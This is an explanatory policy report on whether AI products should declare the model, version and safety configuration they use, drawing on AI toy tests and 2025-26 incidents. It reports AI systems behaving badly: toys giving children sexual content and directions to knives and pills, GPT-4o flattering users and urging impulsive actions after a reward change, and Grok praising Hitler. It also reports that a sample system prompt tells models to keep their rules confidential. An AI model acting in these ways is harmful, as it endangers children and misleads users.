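# Disclosing which foundation model sits inside a consumer product

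## What is inside an AI product

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that many products can build on. A company that makes one and releases it, or sells access to it, is a model supplier. Most companies that sell AI tutors, companions and writing aids do not train their own model. These product makers build a supplier's model into a product that they sell under their own name. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used AI agents (products that carry out tasks with little supervision), nearly all of which relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini, the model families of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

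Buyers often cannot find out which model they are using. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that users may not know an application runs on a foundation model. Some makers volunteer a little information in their privacy policies. *What's On Your Mind?* (Georgiou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines the policies of 25 popular Android apps for mental health and life coaching. In 14 of them, the maker stated that outside AI companies process users' data, but only five makers named a company. The other nine used general terms such as "AI services".

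A model declaration is a statement of which model a product uses, which version (the exact release), and which safety configuration (the instructions, filters and settings around the model). The policy question is whether product makers should have to give one, and to whom.

### One message through a homework app

Pencilcase is a hypothetical homework app for students aged 11 to 16. A small company makes it and pays a supplier for the AI model. A fourteen-year-old types, "How many days can a person go without food? It's for biology." The question may or may not really be for biology.

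The message goes from the phone to Pencilcase's own server. The student sees only the screen. A skilled outsider can see slightly more by recording the phone's network traffic, as Georgiou and colleagues did for the 20 apps they could use without an organisation's access code. They typed a marker phrase, "PURPLE-CANARY-1234", into the chatbots and tracked where it went. In five apps whose traffic they could decrypt, they traced the phrase to the app maker's servers but no further. They could identify an AI service only when an app called it directly from the phone, as the coaching app Rocky did with Amazon's voice generator, or when the app's own data revealed it. The Pencilcase app doesn't call any AI service directly, so an outsider can trace its traffic only to Pencilcase's server.

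On the server, the company puts its system prompt before the student's words. This prompt gives the model standing instructions to tutor students aged 11 to 16, give hints before answers, and not give dieting advice. The supplier may have placed its own instructions above these. According to *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025), the supplier's instructions take precedence over the product maker's, and the product maker's over the user's. Each company typically sees only the layer it wrote, and the user sees neither. The user cannot rely on the chatbot to reveal them, because a sample prompt that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service suggests to product makers instructs the model to decline such questions on the ground that its rules are "confidential and permanent". Yet this hidden layer changes the output. All six commercial models tested in *Position is Power* produced more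 biased descriptions of demographic groups when demographic information was in the system prompt instead of the user's message.

The input filter, often a second model, then checks the message before the main model receives it. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides ready-made filter rules written for gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter). The rules cover six subjects, including harmful body ideals and behaviours, which the student's question comes close to. OpenAI encourages developers to adapt and extend the rules, so two apps that start from the same text may block different things. Pencilcase's filter scores the question as borderline and lets it through, and only Pencilcase has a record of that.

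Pencilcase then sends the message to another company through an API, a connection that lets a product send text to a model on someone else's servers and get an answer back. The request contains the system prompt, the student's words and the name of the model Pencilcase wants. What the supplier keeps depends on the contract. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or a risk of harm requires it. Approved customers can instead have Zero Data Retention, under which, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company retains neither prompts nor responses after processing and its staff cannot review them, with an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse. Only Pencilcase, the company a parent would blame, could then have a full record of the conversation.

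The supplier controls the model itself, and Pencilcase can only choose it by name. That name may refer to one fixed version, or it may be an alias, which the supplier can point to a newer version without the product maker doing anything. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company updated the model behind its alias "chat-latest" on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. A product using that alias would have changed models three times in under four months, though OpenAI recommends other models for finished products. A model's behavior can also change under a specific name. On September 25, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault that had degraded their image understanding and advised customers to rerun their tests on images, but it kept the same model names. A student who photographed the same geometry problem before and after the fix could have received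 different answers, even though a label would have named the same model both times.

The model's reply goes back to Pencilcase's server, where an output filter checks it and may replace it, for example with a suggestion to talk to a school nurse. The student sees the final text and cannot tell who wrote it. The supplier does not learn whether the student read the model's reply. Pencilcase controls nearly all of the app's safety configuration, which consists of the system prompt, both filters and the age setting.

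### Three items and four recipients

A declaration could go to the public, to business customers (such as a school district that buys Pencilcase for its classrooms), to regulators, or to investigators after harm occurs. The meaning of "disclosure" depends on the recipient and the item being disclosed.

| Recipient | Model | Version | Safety configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | A line in the app with the names of supplier and model | The current release, so that a researcher can repeat a test | A plain account of the age setting and of what the filters block |
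| Business customers | A contract term that names the model and limits substitutions | Notice before a change, with time to retest | A list of controls, including those the district can alter |
| Regulators | A register entry, so that officials can find every product on one model | A dated history of changes | The full system prompt and filter rules, in confidence |
| Investigators | The model that produced the reply in question | The release in use at that minute | The prompt, settings and filter results for that one conversation |

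The public needs to know which model a product uses, while investigators need records of what the product did, and a company can provide either without the other. Pencilcase could name the right model in its app and still have deleted everything that would explain a particular reply. Who receives the information matters most for the safety configuration, since publishing a system prompt may help people write messages that get around it.

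How useful a model's name is on its own depends on what the supplier has published about that model. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) reports that the average score on Stanford's index of supplier transparency fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025.

Existing privacy notices are not model declarations either, even when they name AI companies. The journaling app Rosebud names OpenAI, Anthropic and Groq in its privacy policy, but not Google. Georgiou and colleagues found that the app downloaded a list of the models it used in production, which included Google's Gemma. The policy may still be a complete list of the companies that receive user data, because Gemma is open-weight and another company can run it without sending Google anything. Groq, for example, runs other companies' open-weight models on its own chips.

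### When one name is not enough

Pencilcase so far has one main model, one supplier and a direct contract between them. Many products are less tidy.

Some products switch models from one message to the next. Microsoft sells a "model router" that product makers use as if it were a single model. The router picks a model for each request from a pool, which the current documentation lists as 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI. In its default mode, it picks the most cost-effective of the models whose expected quality on that prompt is within a small margin of the best, for example 1 to 2 per cent. If a model fails, the router redirects the request to another. Microsoft also adds models to the pool without changing the router's version label, "2025-11-18", so a disclosure that gave only the label would stay accurate but would not show that the pool had changed. A product maker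 can avoid this by choosing an older, frozen version or a fixed subset of models.

A product that switches between models can still disclose which one it used. Microsoft explains that each response from the router has a field identifying the model that produced it, so the product maker can log this information and show it to users. In *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026), GitHub says that users of its coding assistant can see the model's name by hovering over a response. Products may also switch models for safety. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT had begun testing a system that may move sensitive or emotional messages to a different model, one message at a time. In such a product, different models may handle ordinary homework and the question about fasting.

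Instead of renting a model, Pencilcase could download an open-weight one, train it further on worked maths solutions and call the result Pencilcase Tutor. Pencilcase Tutor would be a derived model, and the model it started from would be its base model. Declaring that the app uses "Pencilcase Tutor" would be accurate but would not tell a buyer which model it was built from. A useful declaration would have to name the base model, which may itself derive from another. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found only seven model suppliers that disclosed which other models their own depended on. *Model Maps* (2026) argues that mandatory disclosure should cover such dependencies, and expects some suppliers to resist by calling them trade secrets.

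When a model runs on the phone, the product maker may not know which version it is. Apple told developers in February 2026 that its on-device model changes when a person updates to iOS 26.4, and that they should test their prompts again. On Android, Google's *Gemini Nano* documentation describes a system service that runs the model and keeps it up to date. Two students with the same release of Pencilcase could therefore have different models. Behaviour may differ even between phones with the same operating system. In *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer reported that requests which an iPhone 17 Pro Max completed could fail on an iPhone 16, and asked whether an app can find out which variant it is using. An Apple designer confirmed the findings. Pencilcase's maker could declare no more in advance than "Apple's on-device model,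 as installed".

Finally, a reseller may stand between supplier and product maker. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Data retention* page sets out the terms for two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. AWS keeps prompts and replies for up to 30 days and may have people review them, because Anthropic makes review a condition of access, but Anthropic, which knows the models best, does not receive them. Companies see little of the supply chain beyond the parties they have contracts with, a limit that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls the "accountability horizon", a term from Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues. A supplier may therefore not know which products contain its model, which is a reason to put any duty to declare on the product maker.

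### Auditability and incident attribution

Supporters of disclosure make two main claims. One is that declarations would make products easier to audit. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, observe that auditors mostly test either a foundation model alone or a finished application as a black box. Testing only the model misses what the product maker has added, while testing the application can show that something went wrong but often not why. Supporters argue that an auditor who knew Pencilcase's model, version and safety configuration could compare the app's behaviour with published results for the same model and look for the source of any difference. Because many products share a few model families, a finding about one product could also direct auditors to others.

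The other claim concerns incident attribution, which means working out whether a harm came from the model, its safety configuration or the rest of the product. Suppose Pencilcase had answered the student with a fasting plan. The model might have been prone to such answers, the system prompt might have omitted the student's age, or a filter might have been off. Or no single part might have been at fault. In Neumann and Singh's example, an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a workplace support chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate AI service classifies the case as a crisis, and an open-weight model writes a reply to match, so a passing remark ends up as a formal report.

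*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that companies in the chain keep their knowledge of risks to themselves, probably to protect commercial confidentiality, and may not know that they have created a risk. Even a willing product maker may struggle to explain its product's answers. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes developers who cannot probe a supplier's model as they would their own and have to build their explanations from the supplier's. Supporters of disclosure claim that investigators could use a declaration, backed by records, to find out which parts were present and which company to ask about each. Product makers and suppliers object to both claims on grounds of trade secrecy, free speech and security.

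## AI toys and the problem of tracing a harmful answer

AI toys are a good test of the claim about incident attribution. The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer advocacy group, has tested them repeatedly since 2025 and noted, where it could, which model each toy used. Most of these toys are plush animals or small robots that work much like Pencilcase, but through a microphone and speaker.

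### The Kumma bear

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes PIRG's first round of tests, for which researchers bought four toys. One could not hold an internet connection long enough to test. The other three were Miko 3, a small robot on wheels; Grok, a plush rocket from the company Curio, unrelated to xAI's model of the same name; and Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. The researchers asked each toy where to find dangerous objects and what it knew about sex, drugs and violence. They asked at the start of a conversation and again in longer sessions of ten minutes to an hour. No children took part. The toys' answers varied from one attempt to the next, so the published replies are a sample.

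All three toys mostly deflected questions about mature topics early in a conversation, but Kumma's safeguards failed in the longer sessions. Once a researcher raised a sexual topic, the bear's replies became steadily more explicit and introduced new topics, including teacher-student role play. It also suggested where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags.

Kumma used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and the researchers got both the sexual content and the list of household dangers with that model. But the bear's owner could choose other models on a website. The researchers had set the bear to Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, when they asked how to light a match and got the detailed answer they quote in full.

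Later accounts left out that detail. The OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a public database of AI incidents, attributes the match-lighting instructions to a toy "using GPT-4o". GPT-4o may well have produced similar instructions on another occasion, but an investigator who started from the OECD's entry would have asked OpenAI about an answer that came from Mistral's model. A label on the box would not have prevented the mistake, since GPT-4o was the default model. The investigator would have needed a record of which model was in use during that conversation, and FoloToy gave parents no record of conversations.

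FoloToy's product page described Kumma as "powered by GPT-4o", so PIRG knew which supplier to approach. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after the report came out, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI told reporters the suspension was "for violating our policies", according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling all its toys and announced a safety audit.

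PIRG found much less information about the models in the other two toys. Curio's privacy policy listed OpenAI and Perplexity among the companies that might receive a child's data, but did not specify which models the rocket used. Miko did not name a model on Miko 3's packaging or product page. Its website described a sister product, the Miko Mini, as "powered by GPT", which could mean OpenAI's models or the general type of technology. Miko's engineers later told WSB-TV, an American television station, that the Mini's model was designed from scratch.

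Even if every company had named the model in its toy, that might not have explained why these two toys did better. Curio's rocket may also have used an OpenAI model, yet it stayed within its limits in long sessions. Miko 3 retained almost nothing from one question to the next, so its conversations had little chance to drift. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows, so a toy with a short memory could pass PIRG's test with the same model that failed in Kumma.

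### Claims that nobody could confirm

Kumma was back on sale before the end of November 2025. FoloToy now said on its website that the bear used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by China's ByteDance, according to an AFP story carried by LexisNexis. At about the same time, the bear's settings page offered versions of GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model. Neither FoloToy nor OpenAI confirmed that OpenAI had restored access, according to Particle.news' *AI Teddy Bear Returns to Sale as Confusion Grows*. Landymore's article is headlined *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, but its text says only that OpenAI "seemingly" did so.

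When PIRG tested Kumma again that December, the bear no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual practices. FoloToy credited better moderation, and had told PIRG that it used its own moderation system instead of OpenAI's filters. But the model had apparently changed at the same time. With no record of either change, outsiders could not tell which one had stopped the harmful answers.

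The December tests also covered the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which its maker sold for children aged three and up and advertised as using GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. The bunny took about 20 minutes to reach sexual topics, compared with ten for Kumma, as Landymore reports in *Another AI-Powered Children's Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations*. OpenAI said that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from the company's domain, but was still investigating whether Alilo's traffic reached its API by another route. From the domain search alone, OpenAI could not rule out that Alilo had opened an account with a different email address or bought access through a reseller. Alilo might also have advertised GPT-4o mini while using a different model. The company told NBC News that it was conducting a detailed review.

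In March 2026 PIRG found more than 20 toys whose makers claimed to use OpenAI's models and five whose makers claimed to use Google's, according to NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewritten copy of an NBC News story. Some makers misspelt the names of OpenAI's products or claimed to use models from both companies. Google forbids developers to use its models in products aimed at people under 18, so either the claims about those five toys were false or their makers were in breach of contract. Gadget Review's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* nevertheless presented the makers' claims as fact.

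PIRG also applied for developer access at five suppliers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, as Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. Only Anthropic asked what the researchers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The researchers then built a chatbot imitating an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, including Anthropic's, in less than 15 minutes each. OpenAI said that its rules protecting minors apply to every developer and that it runs automated checks for harmful use. Anthropic said that developers must use age-appropriate safeguards and tell users that a product uses AI. Google and xAI did not respond to NBC's request for comment.

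The sign-ups show how little a supplier may know about its customers. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, said that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone planning to make a product for children. A supplier that never asks cannot give investigators such a list, so they must rely on what the toy makers choose to advertise.

### Who is right about GPT-5.1?

PIRG also found that FoloToy was still offering GPT-5.1. When the researchers asked OpenAI about this, it said that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Both claims can be true, because OpenAI was describing FoloToy's status as a customer, not which model was in the toy.

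PIRG's report raises the possibility that FoloToy's claim to be using GPT-5.1 was false. Landymore suggests that FoloToy could have opened a new OpenAI account under another name, or could be using one of OpenAI's open-weight models. GPT-5.1 is not open-weight, so if FoloToy is using an open-weight model, it named the wrong OpenAI model. FoloToy could also have bought access through a reseller.

Records held by FoloToy and OpenAI could show which of these explanations is correct. A tester would select GPT-5.1 on the settings page, speak an unusual phrase to the bear and note the time. FoloToy's server log should show where the company sent that phrase, which model it requested and what identifier came back with the reply. OpenAI could then search its records for the same request.

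| Explanation | FoloToy's log | OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| New account under another name | A request to OpenAI for GPT-5.1 | The same request, under an unfamiliar customer |
| Purchase through a reseller | A request to the reseller | The reseller's traffic, or nothing if the reseller runs the model itself |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | A request to a server that runs a downloaded model | Nothing |
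| False claim | A request for some other company's model | Nothing |

OpenAI's records alone would not distinguish between the last two rows, and FoloToy could edit its own log. Using both makes faking harder, because OpenAI would have no record of a reply identifier that FoloToy invented. A reseller's records would supply the remaining information. The records would have to be compared before OpenAI deletes its logs, and OpenAI would have no prompts to search for a customer with Zero Data Retention. Without such records, outsiders can only try to identify a model from the way it answers.

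A regulator with the power to request both sets of records could make this check privately, without either company publishing anything. PIRG had no such power, and OpenAI gave it no further explanation. Cross told Landymore that there is "a stated public interest" in people knowing which AI models they interact with. But FoloToy had already told the public which model it used, and people still did not know whether that was true.

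### Twelve invented toys

PIRG tested seven toys for its November 2026 report, and two of them gave sexually explicit answers and directions to dangerous household items. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) identifies them as the GoLabs AI Panda and, for the second year running, the Alilo bunny. Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on. Another toy, Kumma, now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Belsky reports in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (2026) that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys PIRG had flagged. If other toys shared whatever had failed in the panda and the bunny, the retailers had no easy way to identify those toys.

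Supporters of disclosure say that model names would help trace harmful answers. Suppose a tester buys twelve toys, asks each the same questions for an hour, and sees six of them fail. Without model names, the tester can report only that half the toys are unsafe. If every maker had declared its model, the tester might see that five of the six toys using model A failed, compared with one of the six using model B.

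If the model made no difference and the six failures fell on the twelve toys at random, model A's toys would have five or six of them only about 4 per cent of the time (37 of 924 arrangements). Counting equally lopsided results against model B doubles this to 8 per cent. This is far from proof, but it's enough to decide what to do next. The tester can ask supplier A about the failures, a retailer can check its other toys that use model A, and a regulator with a register of declarations can find untested toys that use it.

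Suppose the tester then learns which toys have an output filter.

| | Toys using model A | Toys using model B |
|---|---|---|
| No output filter | 5 toys, 5 failures | 1 toy, 1 failure |
| Output filter | 1 toy, no failures | 5 toys, no failures |

Every toy without a filter failed and every toy with one passed, whichever model it used. The totals for each model are the same as before, but the filter now accounts for all twelve results. Ordinary business reasons could produce this pattern. Model A might be cheaper and so attract makers who spend little on safety. In that case, a tester who knew only the model names would have suspected supplier A, even though the toy makers had left out the filter. Or supplier B might switch on a filter for every customer by default, and then it would be fair to ask supplier A why it does not do the same.

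The second table doesn't rule out model A as the cause, either. Only one toy combines model A with a filter, and only one uses model B without a filter, so each of those comparisons depends on a single toy. To find the cause, the tester would have to replace model A with model B in one failing toy, keeping its system prompt and settings the same. A separate test would keep model A and add a filter. Each test would need many repetitions, because the same toy can answer the same question differently. Kumma's choice of models would have allowed part of this experiment if FoloToy kept the same prompt and filters for each model. For most toys, only the maker could run the experiment.

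The example supports a limited version of the attribution argument. Model names are easy to collect, and they narrow a search across many products. But a tester cannot use them to identify what caused a failure without also knowing the safety configuration, and some failures come from the configuration alone.

Keeping configuration records has more drawbacks than disclosing the model's name, and with toys the main one is the risk to privacy. Curio says it deletes a child's audio after converting it to text and keeps the transcript for 90 days so that parents can read it. A complete transcript would help an investigator, but it is also a detailed record of what a child confided to a toy. A maker could reduce the risk by logging only the time, the model, the version of the system prompt and each filter's result. An investigator could then match the log to a harmful answer that a parent had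 recorded or written down. Without such a record of the answer, the log would show how the toy was set up but not what the child heard.

### Bans and labels

Sixty-seven organisations and 42 individuals have jointly called on toy makers to be more open. On November 23, 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts went further and asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show they are safe. They had found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site. Many of the listings promoted a toy for children as young as three but gave its age setting as 16 to 18. Amazon replied that it requires sellers to comply with the law, and eBay said that it continually reviews its policies.

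California's SB 867 proposed to suspend sales of toys with companion chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a package of child safety laws on September 10, 2026, as Lecher reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026). In November, toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) described a pause on California sales of AI chatbot toys for under-16s, effective January 1. The blog gives no bill number, but the measure matches SB 867, so the bill has probably become law. While a pause lasts, it removes the need to know which model is in a new toy, but it doesn't help a family trace an answer from a toy they already own. If the rule depends on the seller's stated age range, toys listed with an age setting of 16 to 18 could escape it.

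Maryland's HB 1261 would instead require a label showing that a toy uses AI, but not which model. Talking toys existed before today's chatbots. Mattel's 2015 Hello Barbie selected its replies from thousands of lines that writers had prepared, whereas a toy like Kumma can produce a sentence that nobody at the company has read. Parents in a shop may not be able to tell the two kinds apart, and the label would help them. It would not have shown PIRG which supplier to contact about Kumma, but FoloToy's own product page did.

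## Failures in 2025 that a model's name does not explain

PIRG's researchers often had to guess which model was in a toy. In three failures in 2025, the model was known, but its name explained very little. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each sell a chatbot built on their own models, and each published an account of what had gone wrong. Because each company makes both the model and the product, it could examine every layer from the model to the screen, which a small company like Pencilcase cannot do. However, outsiders could check only parts of the companies' accounts.

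### GPT-4o, April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The name did not change, and OpenAI counted five major updates under it in GPT-4o's first year in ChatGPT.

The problem came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

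OpenAI's automated tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and the company released it. By Sunday, April 27, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night as a quick patch. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

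Over six days, someone talking to "GPT-4o" could have used the old version, the new one, the new one with a corrective prompt, and the old one again. OpenAI did not say what share of users was affected, though its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's total at 500 million people a week. To attribute a bad answer from that week to a version, an investigator would need to know when the conversation took place. Even that might not be enough during the rollout and the rollback, because some users already had the other version.

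OpenAI's public *Model Release Notes* include an entry for the update, dated April 25, which describes "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations. A reader of that entry would have had little reason to check for flattery. OpenAI later conceded that the notes had too little information, but it could not have disclosed the sycophancy that day because it did not yet know about it. A duty to declare changes would tell people when a model changed and what the change was meant to do, but the effect might still take days to discover.

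OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates, and it now describes many of them. For example, it described a change on May 28, 2026 that made GPT-5.5 Instant's responses easier to read but didn't change the model's name.

### Grok, July 2025

On July 8, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and described how to break into a user's house and assault him. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code upstream of the bot brought back instructions that the company had retired. The update went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7 and stayed live for 16 hours.

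Staff noticed the posts on the morning of July 8. They found the lines responsible by removing parts of the instructions and comparing the results. One line was an instruction to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending people. Another was to reflect the tone and language of the post Grok was answering, and a third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". These instructions led Grok to echo whatever extremist views were already in a thread.

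Members of Congress suspected Grok's model and asked why a reasonable observer shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected its training data. Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, told them that the company had not altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning, and that other services using the model were unaffected, Jewish Insider reported. If that is right, a declaration of Grok's model and version would have been accurate for all 16 hours but would not have helped explain the posts.

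Lim's answer does not fully settle that question. The ablations xAI described varied the instructions but kept the same model, so they could only find a cause in the instructions. Another company's model, given the same three lines, might have matched the tone of an angry post and still declined to praise Hitler. Testing that would require swapping the model, which would also have resolved the case of the twelve toys, but xAI reported no such test. Its account establishes that the retired lines set off the posts, but not whether the model also contributed.

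### Claude, August and September 2025

A model's answers also depend on the serving system, the machines and software that run it. A router sends each request to a server. The model then calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and sampling code picks one. A fault in any of these steps can spoil an answer even if the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the system prompt have not changed.

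Anthropic's Claude models had three such faults at once. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. *Model output quality* (2025), the incident report on Anthropic's status page, says that one fault degraded a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, with the impact growing from August 29. Another affected Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5, and Anthropic later added Claude Opus 3 to the list of affected models. The faults also affected Anthropic's API, so other companies' products could have received the bad answers too.

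InfoQ (2025) reported that 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests were affected in the worst hour, on August 31. An investigator who knew that a harmful reply came from Sonnet 4 in that hour should still have thought the request was probably unaffected, because 84 per cent were. Only Anthropic's record of how it had handled the request could have shown whether it was affected.

Users noticed the faults before Anthropic did, and the company thanked them for detailed reports that helped it isolate the causes. The faults had produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. If Pencilcase had been running on Sonnet 4, its declaration would have stayed entirely true for the whole month. Anthropic's incident report would have been more useful, but only if Pencilcase had logged the model and time of each reply, so that it could at least find the conversations to review.

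### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had a similar failure in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three separate changes, the first two of which overlapped.

| In place | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium, to shorten waits | Users found the tool less intelligent |
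| March 26 to April 10 | Old reasoning cleared after an idle hour; a bug repeated this on every later turn | Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive |
| April 16 to April 20 | A system prompt line limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 | A 3 per cent drop on one evaluation |

The API was unaffected, so the same models behaved normally in other companies' products. Anthropic also introduced the word limit on the same day it released a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. A programmer who moved to Opus 4.7 that day and found it worse at coding would naturally have blamed the model.

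Anthropic had tested the word limit for several weeks and seen no problem. It found the drop only when it removed lines from the prompt one by one and used a broader set of tests. Many of its staff were also using builds of the tool that differed from the public one. Meanwhile, Stella Laurenzo published an independent audit of 6,852 session files, covering 234,760 tool calls, as InfoQ (2026) reports. She found that Claude had started editing code before researching the problem, where previously it had researched first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms match closely. A programmer can do this kind of audit because the tool saves session files, but a parent with a homework app or a talking bear usually has no comparable records to analyse.

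OpenAI made a smaller mistake of the same kind on January 10, 2026, when it unintentionally shortened the "Extended" thinking time of GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT. It restored the setting on February 4, and ChatGPT showed the correct model name throughout.

### What suppliers promise about versions

Suppliers now publish rules about which model names are fixed. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits to never updating the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. "claude-sonnet-4-6" is one fixed release, but the similar-looking "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the newest dated release of that model. Anthropic also warns that the router, the safety classifiers (models that screen messages) and the sampling code can change under a fixed ID and slightly alter behaviour. The 2025 faults occurred in this surrounding software, which the commitment doesn't cover, while the weights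 and configuration stayed the same.

Google designed its aliases ending in "latest" to change models, and "gemini-flash-latest" did so on January 21 and May 19, 2026. But Google also redirects requests for specific models. On October 8 it deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was eight weeks old, and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's changelog had given no earlier warning. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google will do the same to Gemini 4 Argon from December 15, two months after its release. Redirection keeps a product working, which a small maker may prefer to an error message, but the maker can then go on requesting and declaring a model that the product no longer uses.

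OpenAI promises longer notice, with a minimum of six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, though previews may get as little as two weeks. It may move faster if safety or legal compliance requires it. OpenAI emails customers who are using the model and puts the shutdown date in a field that their software can check. The same page shows that on October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice, half the stated minimum, and the page gives no reason. GPT-4o mini, the model that Alilo advertised for its talking bunny, will be retired on the same day. A box printed with that name will then probably be wrong, even if it was accurate before.

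Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Its *Model deprecations* advises customers who buy through a cloud platform to check which dates apply to them rather than rely on an email. The advice is sensible because dates can depend on where a customer buys. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer found one Google page with no shutdown date for the model and another that gave October 20, 2026.

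All these notice periods apply to retirement. When a provider points an alias to a different model, a customer may learn of it only afterwards, or may have to work out the date. In the OpenAI forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, one developer asked when an alias had been switched, and another replied that some changes happen "in sneaky stealth".

### What a product maker can know

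Pencilcase's maker knows which model it asked for. It can avoid aliases, log every request and reply, and read the supplier's changelog. If it buys directly from Anthropic, it can also download a table of its usage by model. It can then honestly declare the model and, where the supplier keeps the name fixed, the version.

Pencilcase cannot inspect the weights or the servers. It can only repeat its test questions and compare the answers, which makes small changes hard to detect. If a fault lowered the model's score on those questions from 80 to 77 per cent, the company would need about 2,900 separate questions before the fault and as many after it to have a four-in-five chance of noticing, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Log probabilities, the numbers from which the sampling code picks each word, could reveal smaller changes, but OpenAI does not provide them for GPT-6 Astra.

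A declaration should therefore distinguish what the maker controls from what it takes on trust. Pencilcase can support the claim that it requests a particular model and that its supplier states that the name is fixed, but not the claim that the model has not changed.

### What a safety-configuration entry could say

Pencilcase does control its own settings, and it could state several of them in a few words.

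| Item | Possible entry | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Age setting | Ages 11 to 16, on every account | How the model's answers differ for that age |
| Input filter | On for all messages, six subjects | How strict it is: the fasting question scored as borderline and passed |
| Output filter | On for all replies | How often it misses something |
| Reasoning effort | Medium | What the user loses compared with high |
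| Last changes | Separate dates for model, prompt and filters | What changed, and with what effect |

Such an entry would be easy to write, and it would be enough to explain some failures. A tester who saw "output filter: off" on six of the twelve toys would have had the explanation at once. The line on reasoning effort would have shown Claude Code's first change, which Anthropic did announce inside the product. A date for the last prompt change would have given programmers another possible cause to consider on April 16, besides Opus 4.7.

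Grok's case is harder because xAI did not mean to bring back the retired instructions. An employee filling in the "last change" line by hand would therefore have entered an earlier date. The line would be reliable only if the software that sends the instructions also wrote the date.

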